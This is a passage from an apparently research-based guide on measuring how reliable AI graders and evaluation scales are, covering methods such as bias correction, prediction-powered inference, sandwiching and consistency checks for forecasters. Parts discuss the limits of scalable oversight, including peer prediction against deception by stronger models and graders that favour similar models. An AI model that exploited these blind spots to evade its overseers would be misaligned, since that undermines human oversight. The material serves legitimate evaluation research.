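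A grader's error rates can change from one system to another even when the questions stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two model graders mark two systems' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the graders were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

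| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both systems | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

The raw pass rates ranked the worse system higher, and correcting them with shared error rates increased its false lead. Using separate error rates for each system removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful.

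On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two systems was small enough to be chance, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. Estimates using shared error rates still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a similar J for both systems as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

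Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger set. Applied to grading, the estimate is

average grader score on all answers + average of (expert label − grader score) on the sample

Suppose a grader marks 2,000 target proofs and accepts 50% of them. Experts mark a random 100 of these and find 40 correct. The grader accepted 36 of those 40 and 12 of the 60 incorrect ones, so its pass rate on the sample was 48%, which is 8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 50% gives an estimate that 42% of all the proofs are correct.

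With S for the grader's score, Y for the expert's label, N for the number of answers and n for the number labelled, the standard error is

√[Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N]

In the sample, Y − S is −1 for 12 proofs, +1 for 4 and 0 for 84, so its variance is 0.154. The variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.25. The standard error is √(0.154/100 + 0.25/2000) = 0.041, so the 95% interval runs from 34% to 50%.

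A biased grader does not bias the estimate, because on average S in the first term cancels −S in the second, leaving only Y. If the grader had accepted every proof, its pass rate would be 100%, the average difference would be −60 points, and the estimate would be 40%, the same rate the experts found.

A poor grader makes the estimate less precise. If the grader tossed a coin for each proof, the standard error would be about 7 points, worse than the 4.9 points from the experts' labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refined version that avoids this by multiplying the grader's scores by a weight λ in both terms. With λ = 0, only the experts' labels count. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67.

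| Method | Estimated share correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 100 labels alone | 40% | 4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from the same labels | 43% | 5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 42% | 4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.67 | 41% | 3.6 points |

The last estimate is about as precise as one from 180 expert labels without a grader. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that Angelopoulos and colleagues' intervals contain the true value at the stated rate, while an earlier method's intervals do so only under very strong assumptions.

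The experts have to label a random sample of the target answers. If they marked only the shortest proofs, the 8-point correction would reflect the grader's error on short proofs. Subtracting an error measured on anchor tasks with a different base rate doesn't work either. In the earlier example of two base rates, 60% of the anchor answers are correct and the grader accepts 62%, 2 points too many. On the targets, 10% are correct and it accepts 27%, 17 points too many. Subtracting the anchors' 2 points would give 25%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true 10%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased under such a shift.

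An evaluator with target labels should therefore use prediction-powered inference. An evaluator with only anchor labels can use the Rogan–Gladen correction but has to assume that the error rates are the same on the target task.

### Results with model graders

On Fiedler's biology questions, prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight and separate labels for each system correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8. The method is unbiased over repeated samples, so an unlucky draw of labelled questions may explain part of the overestimate. With such weak graders, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels.

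Landesberg and Narayan first convert scores with a calibration map and then add the average difference between the labels and the converted scores. They repeated their experiment 50 times with different random samples, again treating GPT-5's ratings, rather than people's, as the "true" ratings. The 95% intervals calculated from the raw scores never contained the true average rating, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. Rankings improved much less, from 91% of pairs of systems in the right order with raw scores to 94% with a calibration map that also used response length.

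Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 labels for each system. If these show that the map's errors don't average to zero, the evaluator should refit the map or stop reporting absolute levels for that system.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Their method's typical error was 0.4 points, against 6.1 for Rogan–Gladen, partly because Rogan–Gladen reduces each score to a pass or a fail. This advantage depended on the first answer winning as often in the labelled pairs as in the rest. It won in 51% of the test pairs. When it won in 30% or 70% of the labelled pairs, their method was off by 14 points, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points.

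All these methods estimate a share or an average, not the probability that one answer is correct. To estimate that probability, the evaluator can use the same labels to fit a calibration map. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, sixteen target labels were enough to fit a map that beat most maps fitted elsewhere.

### Labels that only rule answers out

Some questions span several fields, and no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgments.

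The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options and one expert responsible for each option. For every question, the evaluator picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's option is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one incorrect option. Because the expert is picked at random, every incorrect option is equally likely to be ruled out.

A system that answers correctly never picks the ruled-out option. One that answers incorrectly picks it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

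A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A ruling-out label contains less information than an ordinary one, so the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with sixteen options and 20% accuracy.

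Yin and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5-nano. On MMLU-Pro, 300 ruling-out labels gave an estimated accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 78.0% from the full answer key. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because a single estimate had a standard error of about 8 points. On a task of sorting Japanese financial reports into sixteen industries, the standard error was 16 points, roughly as large as the accuracy. Combining ruling-out labels with ordinary ones gave more stable estimates than either kind alone.

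Yin and colleagues made the labels in these tests from the answer keys instead of asking experts, so every label was correct. Experts make mistakes, and the formula magnifies their effect on the estimate. In the four-option example, if 5% of the labels ruled out the correct option, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%.

Open-ended tasks have no list of options, but Yin and colleagues suggest that some can be given one. When software fails, for example, the options could be its components, and the engineers for each component could say whether it caused the fault. For proofs, experts who look only for errors can still set an upper limit on the share that are correct. If they refute 30% of a random sample, then at most 70% of all the proofs are correct, apart from sampling error.

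### Inferring accuracy from agreement

An evaluator with no labels can still see how often graders agree. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from such data. Their example was doctors who had assessed the same patients.

The simplest version assumes that each grader is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. It also assumes independence, which means that once the truth about an answer is known, one grader's verdict says nothing more about another's. Two graders with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

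agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Writing c for 2 × agreement − 1, this becomes c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). Three graders give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and the solution for the first grader is

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64 and a₁ = 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for grader 2 and 0.7 for grader 3. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement, so the evaluator also has to assume that the graders are usually right.

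Dawid and Skene's full method estimates separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as the provisional truth.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates against it.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to graders with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose three graders have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and half of the answers are correct. If the first grader passes an answer and the other two fail it, the odds that it is correct are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 0.96 to 1, or almost even.

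### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it helps predict someone else's report. Economists and statisticians developed it to encourage honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models. An "expert" predicts the report of one model, the target, before and after seeing the report of another model, the source. The source's score depends on how much its report improves the prediction.

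A simple scoring rule is the change in the log of the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual report. Suppose the expert gives a 50% chance that the target will pass a proof, and raises this to 80% after reading the source's report. The source then scores ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 if the target passes the proof and ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92 if the target fails it. When the 80% is accurate, the average score is 0.19. A report that leaves the prediction unchanged scores 0.

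This rewards informative reports about correctness only if correctness is all the reports have in common. If the source and the target both favour long proofs, a report that a proof is long helps predict the target's verdict and earns a reward, whether or not the proof is sound. Honest reporting can be the best strategy when everyone else is honest, but judging by length may earn just as high a reward when everyone else does the same.

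*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* presents the method as resistant to deception by models stronger than their supervisors. The scores only compare models with each other, so the highest-scoring model could still be wrong about most of the proofs.

### How often language models share errors

Researchers test whether language models err independently by using questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two public collections of responses to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered incorrectly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

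| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The shared errors are still a problem for methods that assume models make errors independently. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

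Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marking model made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit for correct answers to questions the marking model got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity between models, adjusting for accuracy because two good models will often agree just by being right. It found that model graders favour models similar to themselves. It also found, across more than 100 open-weight models, that errors became more similar as capability rose. If that trend continues, replacing old graders with better ones will make each grader more accurate but the panel less independent.

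Shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A weighted vote might have done better, but it would have had to identify the best model without the answer key.

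A common way to express the loss is the effective number of graders. If the errors of k graders have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 among nine model graders, which makes them worth 2.18. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 among ten others, worth about 3.5. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise these numbers above 1/ρ, or 2.6 and 4.9.

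Removing the answer key can increase agreement between graders. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six models graded how well AI systems used software tools. Pairs of graders agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when they saw the correct answer and on 92.6% when they did not. The paper attributes the increase to the prompt, which pushed the verdicts into a narrower range, rather than to genuine consensus. An evaluator who relied on agreement would have concluded that the graders were more accurate without the key.

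### When agreement overstates accuracy

Suppose three graders are all wrong on the same 20% of answers, and on the rest each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each grader's true accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

Any two of them agree on all the blind-spot answers and 82% of the rest, which is 85.6% overall. The agreement formula then gives (2a − 1)² = 0.712, so the estimated accuracy a is 92%.

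| | According to the independence assumption | True |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each grader | 92% | 72% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 98% | 78% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 99.9% | 74% |

If half of the answers are correct and the blind spot affects correct and incorrect answers equally, the three graders' verdicts follow exactly the same pattern as those of three independent graders with 92% accuracy, so collecting more verdicts from them would not reveal the problem. Adding graders with the same blind spot wouldn't help either, because a majority vote could not be right more than 80% of the time.

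Real panels fail in similar ways. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been less than one such item.

A few expert labels can reveal errors that all three graders share. If experts mark twenty random answers on which the graders agree, they should find about five wrong verdicts. If the graders' errors were independent, the chance of finding even one would be about 1%. The experts should include unanimous verdicts in their sample, because marking only the answers on which graders disagree would miss every shared error.

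## Validate the scale where answers are hidden or arrive later

Expert labels can expose errors that all graders share, but only if the experts can recognise a right answer. When they can't, the evaluator can try out the whole procedure on questions whose answers someone else holds, and look at those answers only at the end. The evaluator can also apply the scale to unsolved questions and check it once people have solved some of them, or apply it to questions about the future and check it once the outcomes are known.

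### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed a rehearsal of this kind in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried out a simplified version. Sandwiching needs a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. It then has three steps:

1. Non-experts work with the model until they believe that they can get reliable results from it. They may not consult experts or anything that experts have written.
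2. Experts judge the results.
3. The researchers improve the method and start again.

The goal is a method that non-experts can use correctly the first time, without the second step, because on a real target task no expert would be available to tell them they had failed.

Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of experts, and the participants could only chat with the model. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset. Each group had five people, and each condition had 100 questions. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model did, because the design requires participants who know less than the model.

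| Share of answers correct | Examination questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined by a weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants also stated their confidence, so the experiment tested a probability scale as well as a way of answering questions. On the examination questions, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Without the answer key, the participants would not have known that about sixteen of them were wrong.

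Unlike in the original design, participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them find out which strategies worked. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, so the feedback probably did little to raise the results. But it matters for transfer because it removed what may be the hardest part of the exercise, deciding without an answer key that a method is reliable enough to use.

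Later researchers replaced some of the people with models. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists two methods that researchers have assessed by sandwiching. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a smaller model's imperfect labels train a larger model. In model-written evaluations, a language model writes the test instead of people. Tests of model graders against a hidden key are similar, with the grader replacing the non-experts. The microbiologists who gave Co-Scientist a question they had already answered also withheld their answer from it.

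*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks for which they need such methods, so they also struggle to verify that a method works there. A successful sandwiching experiment is evidence about tasks that experts can judge. Applying the result to tasks they can't judge requires assuming that the method's errors stay the same.

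### From an examination to unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues developed their graders on Humanity's Last Exam, which has known answers, and then used one of them on 500 unsolved questions.

The dataset started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. Rules about age, views and votes cut these to 33,916, model-based screening cut them to 7,685, and human review left 500. Of these, 308 came from two mathematics sites and 35 from the science fiction site, where people often describe part of a plot and ask for the book's title.

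The main grader applied three checks to each answer. It reconstructed the question from the answer alone and compared it with the real one, then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. Each check ran three times, and an answer had to pass every run. The table compares this grader with others on the examination.

| Grader | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers that it accepted |
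|---|---|---|
| o3 with a simple prompt | 21% | 78% |
| o3, each check once | 24% | 42% |
| o3, each check three times (main grader) | 31% | 34% |
| o3, each check five times | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each check three times, both must accept | 40% | 25% |

More checks did not always raise precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Nie and colleagues stress that these graders have no threshold that an evaluator could adjust to get higher precision in exchange for rejecting more correct answers.

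The best figure is also less certain than it looks. The published rates imply that the main grader accepted 71 answers, of which 22 (31%) were correct, and that the pair of models accepted 40, of which 16 (40%) were correct. The 95% intervals for these percentages are about 21% to 42% and 26% to 55%, so the pair's lead may be due to chance. Nie and colleagues also tried 43 versions on the examination, and the best score among so many is likely to overstate how good that version is.

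Most of the graders could not reliably rank the systems that wrote the answers. When Nie and colleagues ranked the systems with six graders of varying strength, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one grader. Simple graders overrated answers from their own model and from others by the same company, so their biases did not cancel out when they compared systems. The main grader removed most of this bias and ranked the systems correctly. But Nie and colleagues needed the answer key to confirm that its ranking was correct, and they advise against ranking systems on unsolved questions using graders' verdicts alone.

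### The check on thirty questions

Nie and colleagues take the graders' similar performance on the 30 answered Stack Exchange questions as evidence of transfer.

This check could have caught a grader that stopped working altogether, but it was too small to confirm the error rates. If 13% of the answers were correct, as on the examination, each model would have supplied only about four correct answers, too few to tell whether a grader still accepts 34% of correct ones. Nie and colleagues had also used the 30 questions to design the graders, and some had public answers that the models might have seen in training.

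### What people found among the accepted answers

Eight models each answered all 500 unsolved questions. The main grader accepted 193 of the 4,000 answers, and these covered 144 questions. Specialists and the people who had asked the questions were able to check answers to 91 of the 144, and found a correct answer to 10.

People checked 106 individual answers that the grader had accepted and found 11 correct, so its precision was about 10%, compared with 31% on the examination. The strongest system, o3-pro, had 75 accepted answers, and 4 of the 46 that people checked were correct. Wrong answers commonly cited references that do not exist. Nie and colleagues suggest that the grader missed these because it relied on reasoning models rather than on models built for searching the web.

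### How much a lower base rate explains

Nie and colleagues do not report the calculations here, which use their published counts. On the examination, the main grader accepted 34% of correct answers and about 11% of incorrect ones, so passing tripled an answer's odds of being correct. If those rates stayed the same and only 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were correct, then out of every 1,000 answers the grader would accept about 14 of the 40 correct ones and about 109 of the 960 incorrect ones. Its precision would be 14 out of 123, or 11%.

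A fall in the base rate from 13% to 4% would therefore be enough to explain the drop in precision, even if the grader distinguished correct from incorrect answers as well as before.

The grader must also have rejected a larger share of incorrect answers on the unsolved questions than on the examination. On the examination, it accepted 34% of correct answers and 11% of incorrect ones. At those rates, it would accept at least 11% of any large set, however few of the answers were correct, but it accepted only 4.8% of the answers to the unsolved questions. The choice of systems doesn't explain the difference, because the acceptance rate was 5.0% for the four models whose answers appeared in both sets.

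The implied base rate depends on how the grader treated correct answers. If its acceptance rate fell by the same proportion for correct and incorrect answers, passing still triples the odds that an answer is correct, and the base rate is still about 4%. If it still accepted 34% of correct answers, the base rate is only about 1.5%. To choose between these estimates, we need to know how many correct answers the grader rejected.

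A smaller comparison by Nie and colleagues included answers the grader had rejected. Reviewers judged 100 answers, from four models on 25 of the unsolved questions. The grader had accepted three of them, one of which was the only answer the reviewers found correct. A share of 1 in 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 5%, so it is consistent with both estimates of the base rate. The reviewers and the grader both rejected every answer from three of the models, so their agreement on those models is little evidence of the grader's skill.

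The 10% precision also comes from a biased sample. Nie and colleagues warn that people more often reached a verdict on wrong answers, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The 87 unchecked answers may therefore include a larger share of correct ones. This could explain part of the fall from 31%, but it would explain the whole fall only if 49 of those 87 answers were correct.

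A random sample of the accepted answers would avoid the bias, as long as specialists could settle every answer drawn. The evaluator also needs a random sample of the rejected answers, which takes more work because, with a base rate of 4%, checking 100 of them would turn up only about three correct ones.

### Newer models and outdated labels

The undated leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* includes newer models than the paper, but also credits models with a total of ten solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest acceptance rate, 88 of its 500 answers, but no verified solutions. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of the 88 anyone had checked, so people may have rejected GPT-5's answers or never read them.

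Precision measured on the 2025 models may greatly underestimate precision on newer ones. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reports that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. If a newer system answered 20% of the unsolved questions correctly and passing still tripled the odds that an answer was correct, about 43% of its accepted answers would be correct. But newer systems may also make mistakes that an older grader doesn't detect, so the factor of three also needs to be checked again.

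A problem may already have been solved when it is labelled "unsolved". *From Solvers to Research* describes a project in which a model and then human experts examined solutions to 700 conjectures that a database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open. The project classed 13 as addressed, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions the search had found in the literature. One problem on the list, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Collections of open problems therefore need maintenance, and *OpenFrontiers* (2026) plans to update the status of its problems regularly.

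These mistakes can help an evaluator, because a forgotten solution can serve as a hidden answer. If the grader has already scored attempts at the problem, the evaluator can compare those scores with the solution once somebody finds it. But the systems or the grader may have seen the solution in training, and problems with forgotten solutions may be easier than the rest.

Systems can produce attempts much faster than people can check them. *Bolzano* (2026) first had experts check proofs for eight problems, then ran 3,800 automated attempts at open problems with feedback from a model that checked the arguments. People still have to assess the resulting mathematics.

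### Consistency checks for forecasts

Many questions about the future will be settled by a known date, so an evaluator can record a forecaster's probabilities now and calculate the Brier score later. When the events are years away, the evaluator needs earlier evidence of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether a forecaster's logical consistency, which anyone can measure immediately, predicts its later accuracy.

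GPT-4o wrote new questions logically related to a set of forecasting questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and, when asked the opposite question, a 60% chance of not winning, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong.

Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by the risk-free profit a trader could make from it, treating the forecaster's probabilities as prices. A trader who moves a price from p₀ to p₁ earns ln(p₁ / p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it does not. In the example, the trader moves both prices from 0.6 to 0.5 and earns ln(0.5 / 0.6) + ln(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.04 whether the candidate wins or loses.

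For a question with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the largest guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p + q = 1. For the same gap, V is larger when the forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 and give a V of 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9 and give a V of 0.06. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of these checks on questions from forecasting platforms.

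### Consistency and accuracy on resolved questions

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters were also accurate, using questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. One set had 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 questions generated from news articles. They tested eight language models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

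The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average inconsistency and its Brier score for five of the ten checks. A positive figure means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
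| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities did best. The simplest check, agreement between a question and its opposite, was associated with better forecasts on the platform questions but worse forecasts on the other set, so an evaluator who had tried only the platform questions would have trusted it too much.

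The combined score did only a little better than the models' error rates on an ordinary examination. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The sample was also small, with at most sixteen forecasters from eight models, each used in two ways. If all sixteen were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.85. The 0.92 is the highest of forty correlations in the paper, so it probably overstates how well that check would do on new forecasters.

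These correlations across forecasters support a ranking of systems, but they do not show that events a consistent system forecasts at 70% happen 70% of the time.

Some checks may also become less useful for telling which forecaster is more accurate as models improve, because nearly every forecaster passes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models rated a bitcoin price above $220,000 as no more likely than one above $200,000, and whether they handled mutually exclusive outcomes correctly. Most models did extremely well on both.

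### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate, as it should if consistency is a good enough stand-in for accuracy. They replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the ones that a trader exploiting their inconsistencies would move them to. The new forecasts did better on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably better on other checks or on the Brier score. The correlation between consistency and accuracy that they had found among existing forecasters did not hold for a forecaster they had adjusted to pass the checks.

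An example shows why the gain is limited. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the correction reduces the sum of the two squared errors from 0.61 to 0.605. If it doesn't, the sum falls from 0.41 to 0.405. The improvement is only 0.005 in both cases, and if the event happens, the forecast on the original question gets worse because it drops from 0.5 to 0.45.

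Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both the consistency and the accuracy of forecasts. They used GPT-5.1 with news search as the forecaster and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for each original one. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of questions and revise the probabilities. They tested this on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after the training data of both the forecaster and the smaller model ended.

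| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% |

Two methods removed every consistency violation, but one improved the Brier score and the other made it worse. The most accurate method left some violations. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same improvement as choosing the nearest consistent forecasts gave. Most of the gain therefore came from the information in the reasoning, not from consistency.

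Platt scaling can create inconsistencies because its parameter b moves every probability in the same direction. The earlier example map, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, turns 0.9 into 0.65 and 0.1 into 0.17. If these are forecasts for an event and its opposite, they add up to 1 before the map but only about 0.8 after it. An evaluator can check a proof grader for the same inconsistency without an answer key, by asking in separate requests for the probability that a proof is correct and the probability that it contains an error, then checking whether the two add up to 1.

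### Distant questions

Inconsistent forecasts show that a forecaster has made an error, even on questions that will not resolve for years. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, the two forecasts must be wrong by at least 0.1 on average, whatever the true probabilities are. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks. A forecaster with a coherent but mistaken view of the world can pass all of them.

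Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Researchers can compare forecasters on these checks now and find out in 2028 whether the more consistent ones were more accurate. Until then, ranking forecasters by these checks relies on a correlation between consistency and accuracy found on questions that resolved over a few months in 2024. Paleka and colleagues hypothesize that this correlation extends to longer horizons and better forecasters.

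An evaluator could test part of that hypothesis sooner by collecting forecasts with deadlines of one month, six months, one year and two years, and calculating the correlation between consistency and accuracy as each deadline passes. If the correlation falls from 0.6 at one month to 0.2 at one year, the evaluator has little reason to rely on consistency for forecasts about 2028. If it stays about the same, the case for using consistency gets stronger, though the correlation may still differ for more distant events.

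The evaluator should wait for each deadline before scoring, because a question such as "Will this happen by the end of 2028?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to each of 100 such questions with four years to run, and 40 of the events happen, ten in each year. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but after one year only ten questions have resolved, all of them yes, so 40% looks far too low. Paleka and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using platform questions whose planned and actual resolution dates both fell between May and mid-August 2024.

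## Validate the scale where only part of the work can be checked

For many tasks, a program can check only part of the work. Automated tests can check how a software change behaves, but not whether other developers will be able to read and maintain the new code. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows, but not that the theorem is new. Even if the check makes no mistakes on the part it covers, a high pass rate can overstate how much of the work is good enough to use.

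An evaluator can measure the difference by scoring the same work twice, once with the automatic check and once with experts who judge the whole piece. The two averages are related by

pass rate − acceptance rate = (share that passes but experts reject) − (share that fails but experts accept)

Suppose 20% of the work passes the automatic check but experts reject it, and another 20% fails the check but experts accept it. The automatic and expert averages are then equal, even though the check and the experts disagree about 40% of the work. The evaluator therefore needs both scores for every piece in at least a random sample. Prediction-powered inference can use that sample to correct the average automatic score on the rest.

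### Software that passes its tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made such a comparison in August 2025. Its *Research Update* used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and passed all the tests for a task in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

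METR's researchers then read 15 attempts and judged that none could be merged into the project's code without substantial further work.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

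The tests helped identify code with a working core function, which is their purpose. The other faults were about as common whether or not an attempt passed, so the test result gave little information about them.

Four passing attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Even if 60% of passing attempts were ready to merge, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 3% of the time. The passing attempts were also close to finished. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one, compared with 1.3 hours for an original task, though it calls these estimates very rough. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, so the gap between passing and being ready to merge may be smaller in other projects.

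### Reviews by the projects' own maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes an AI had written.

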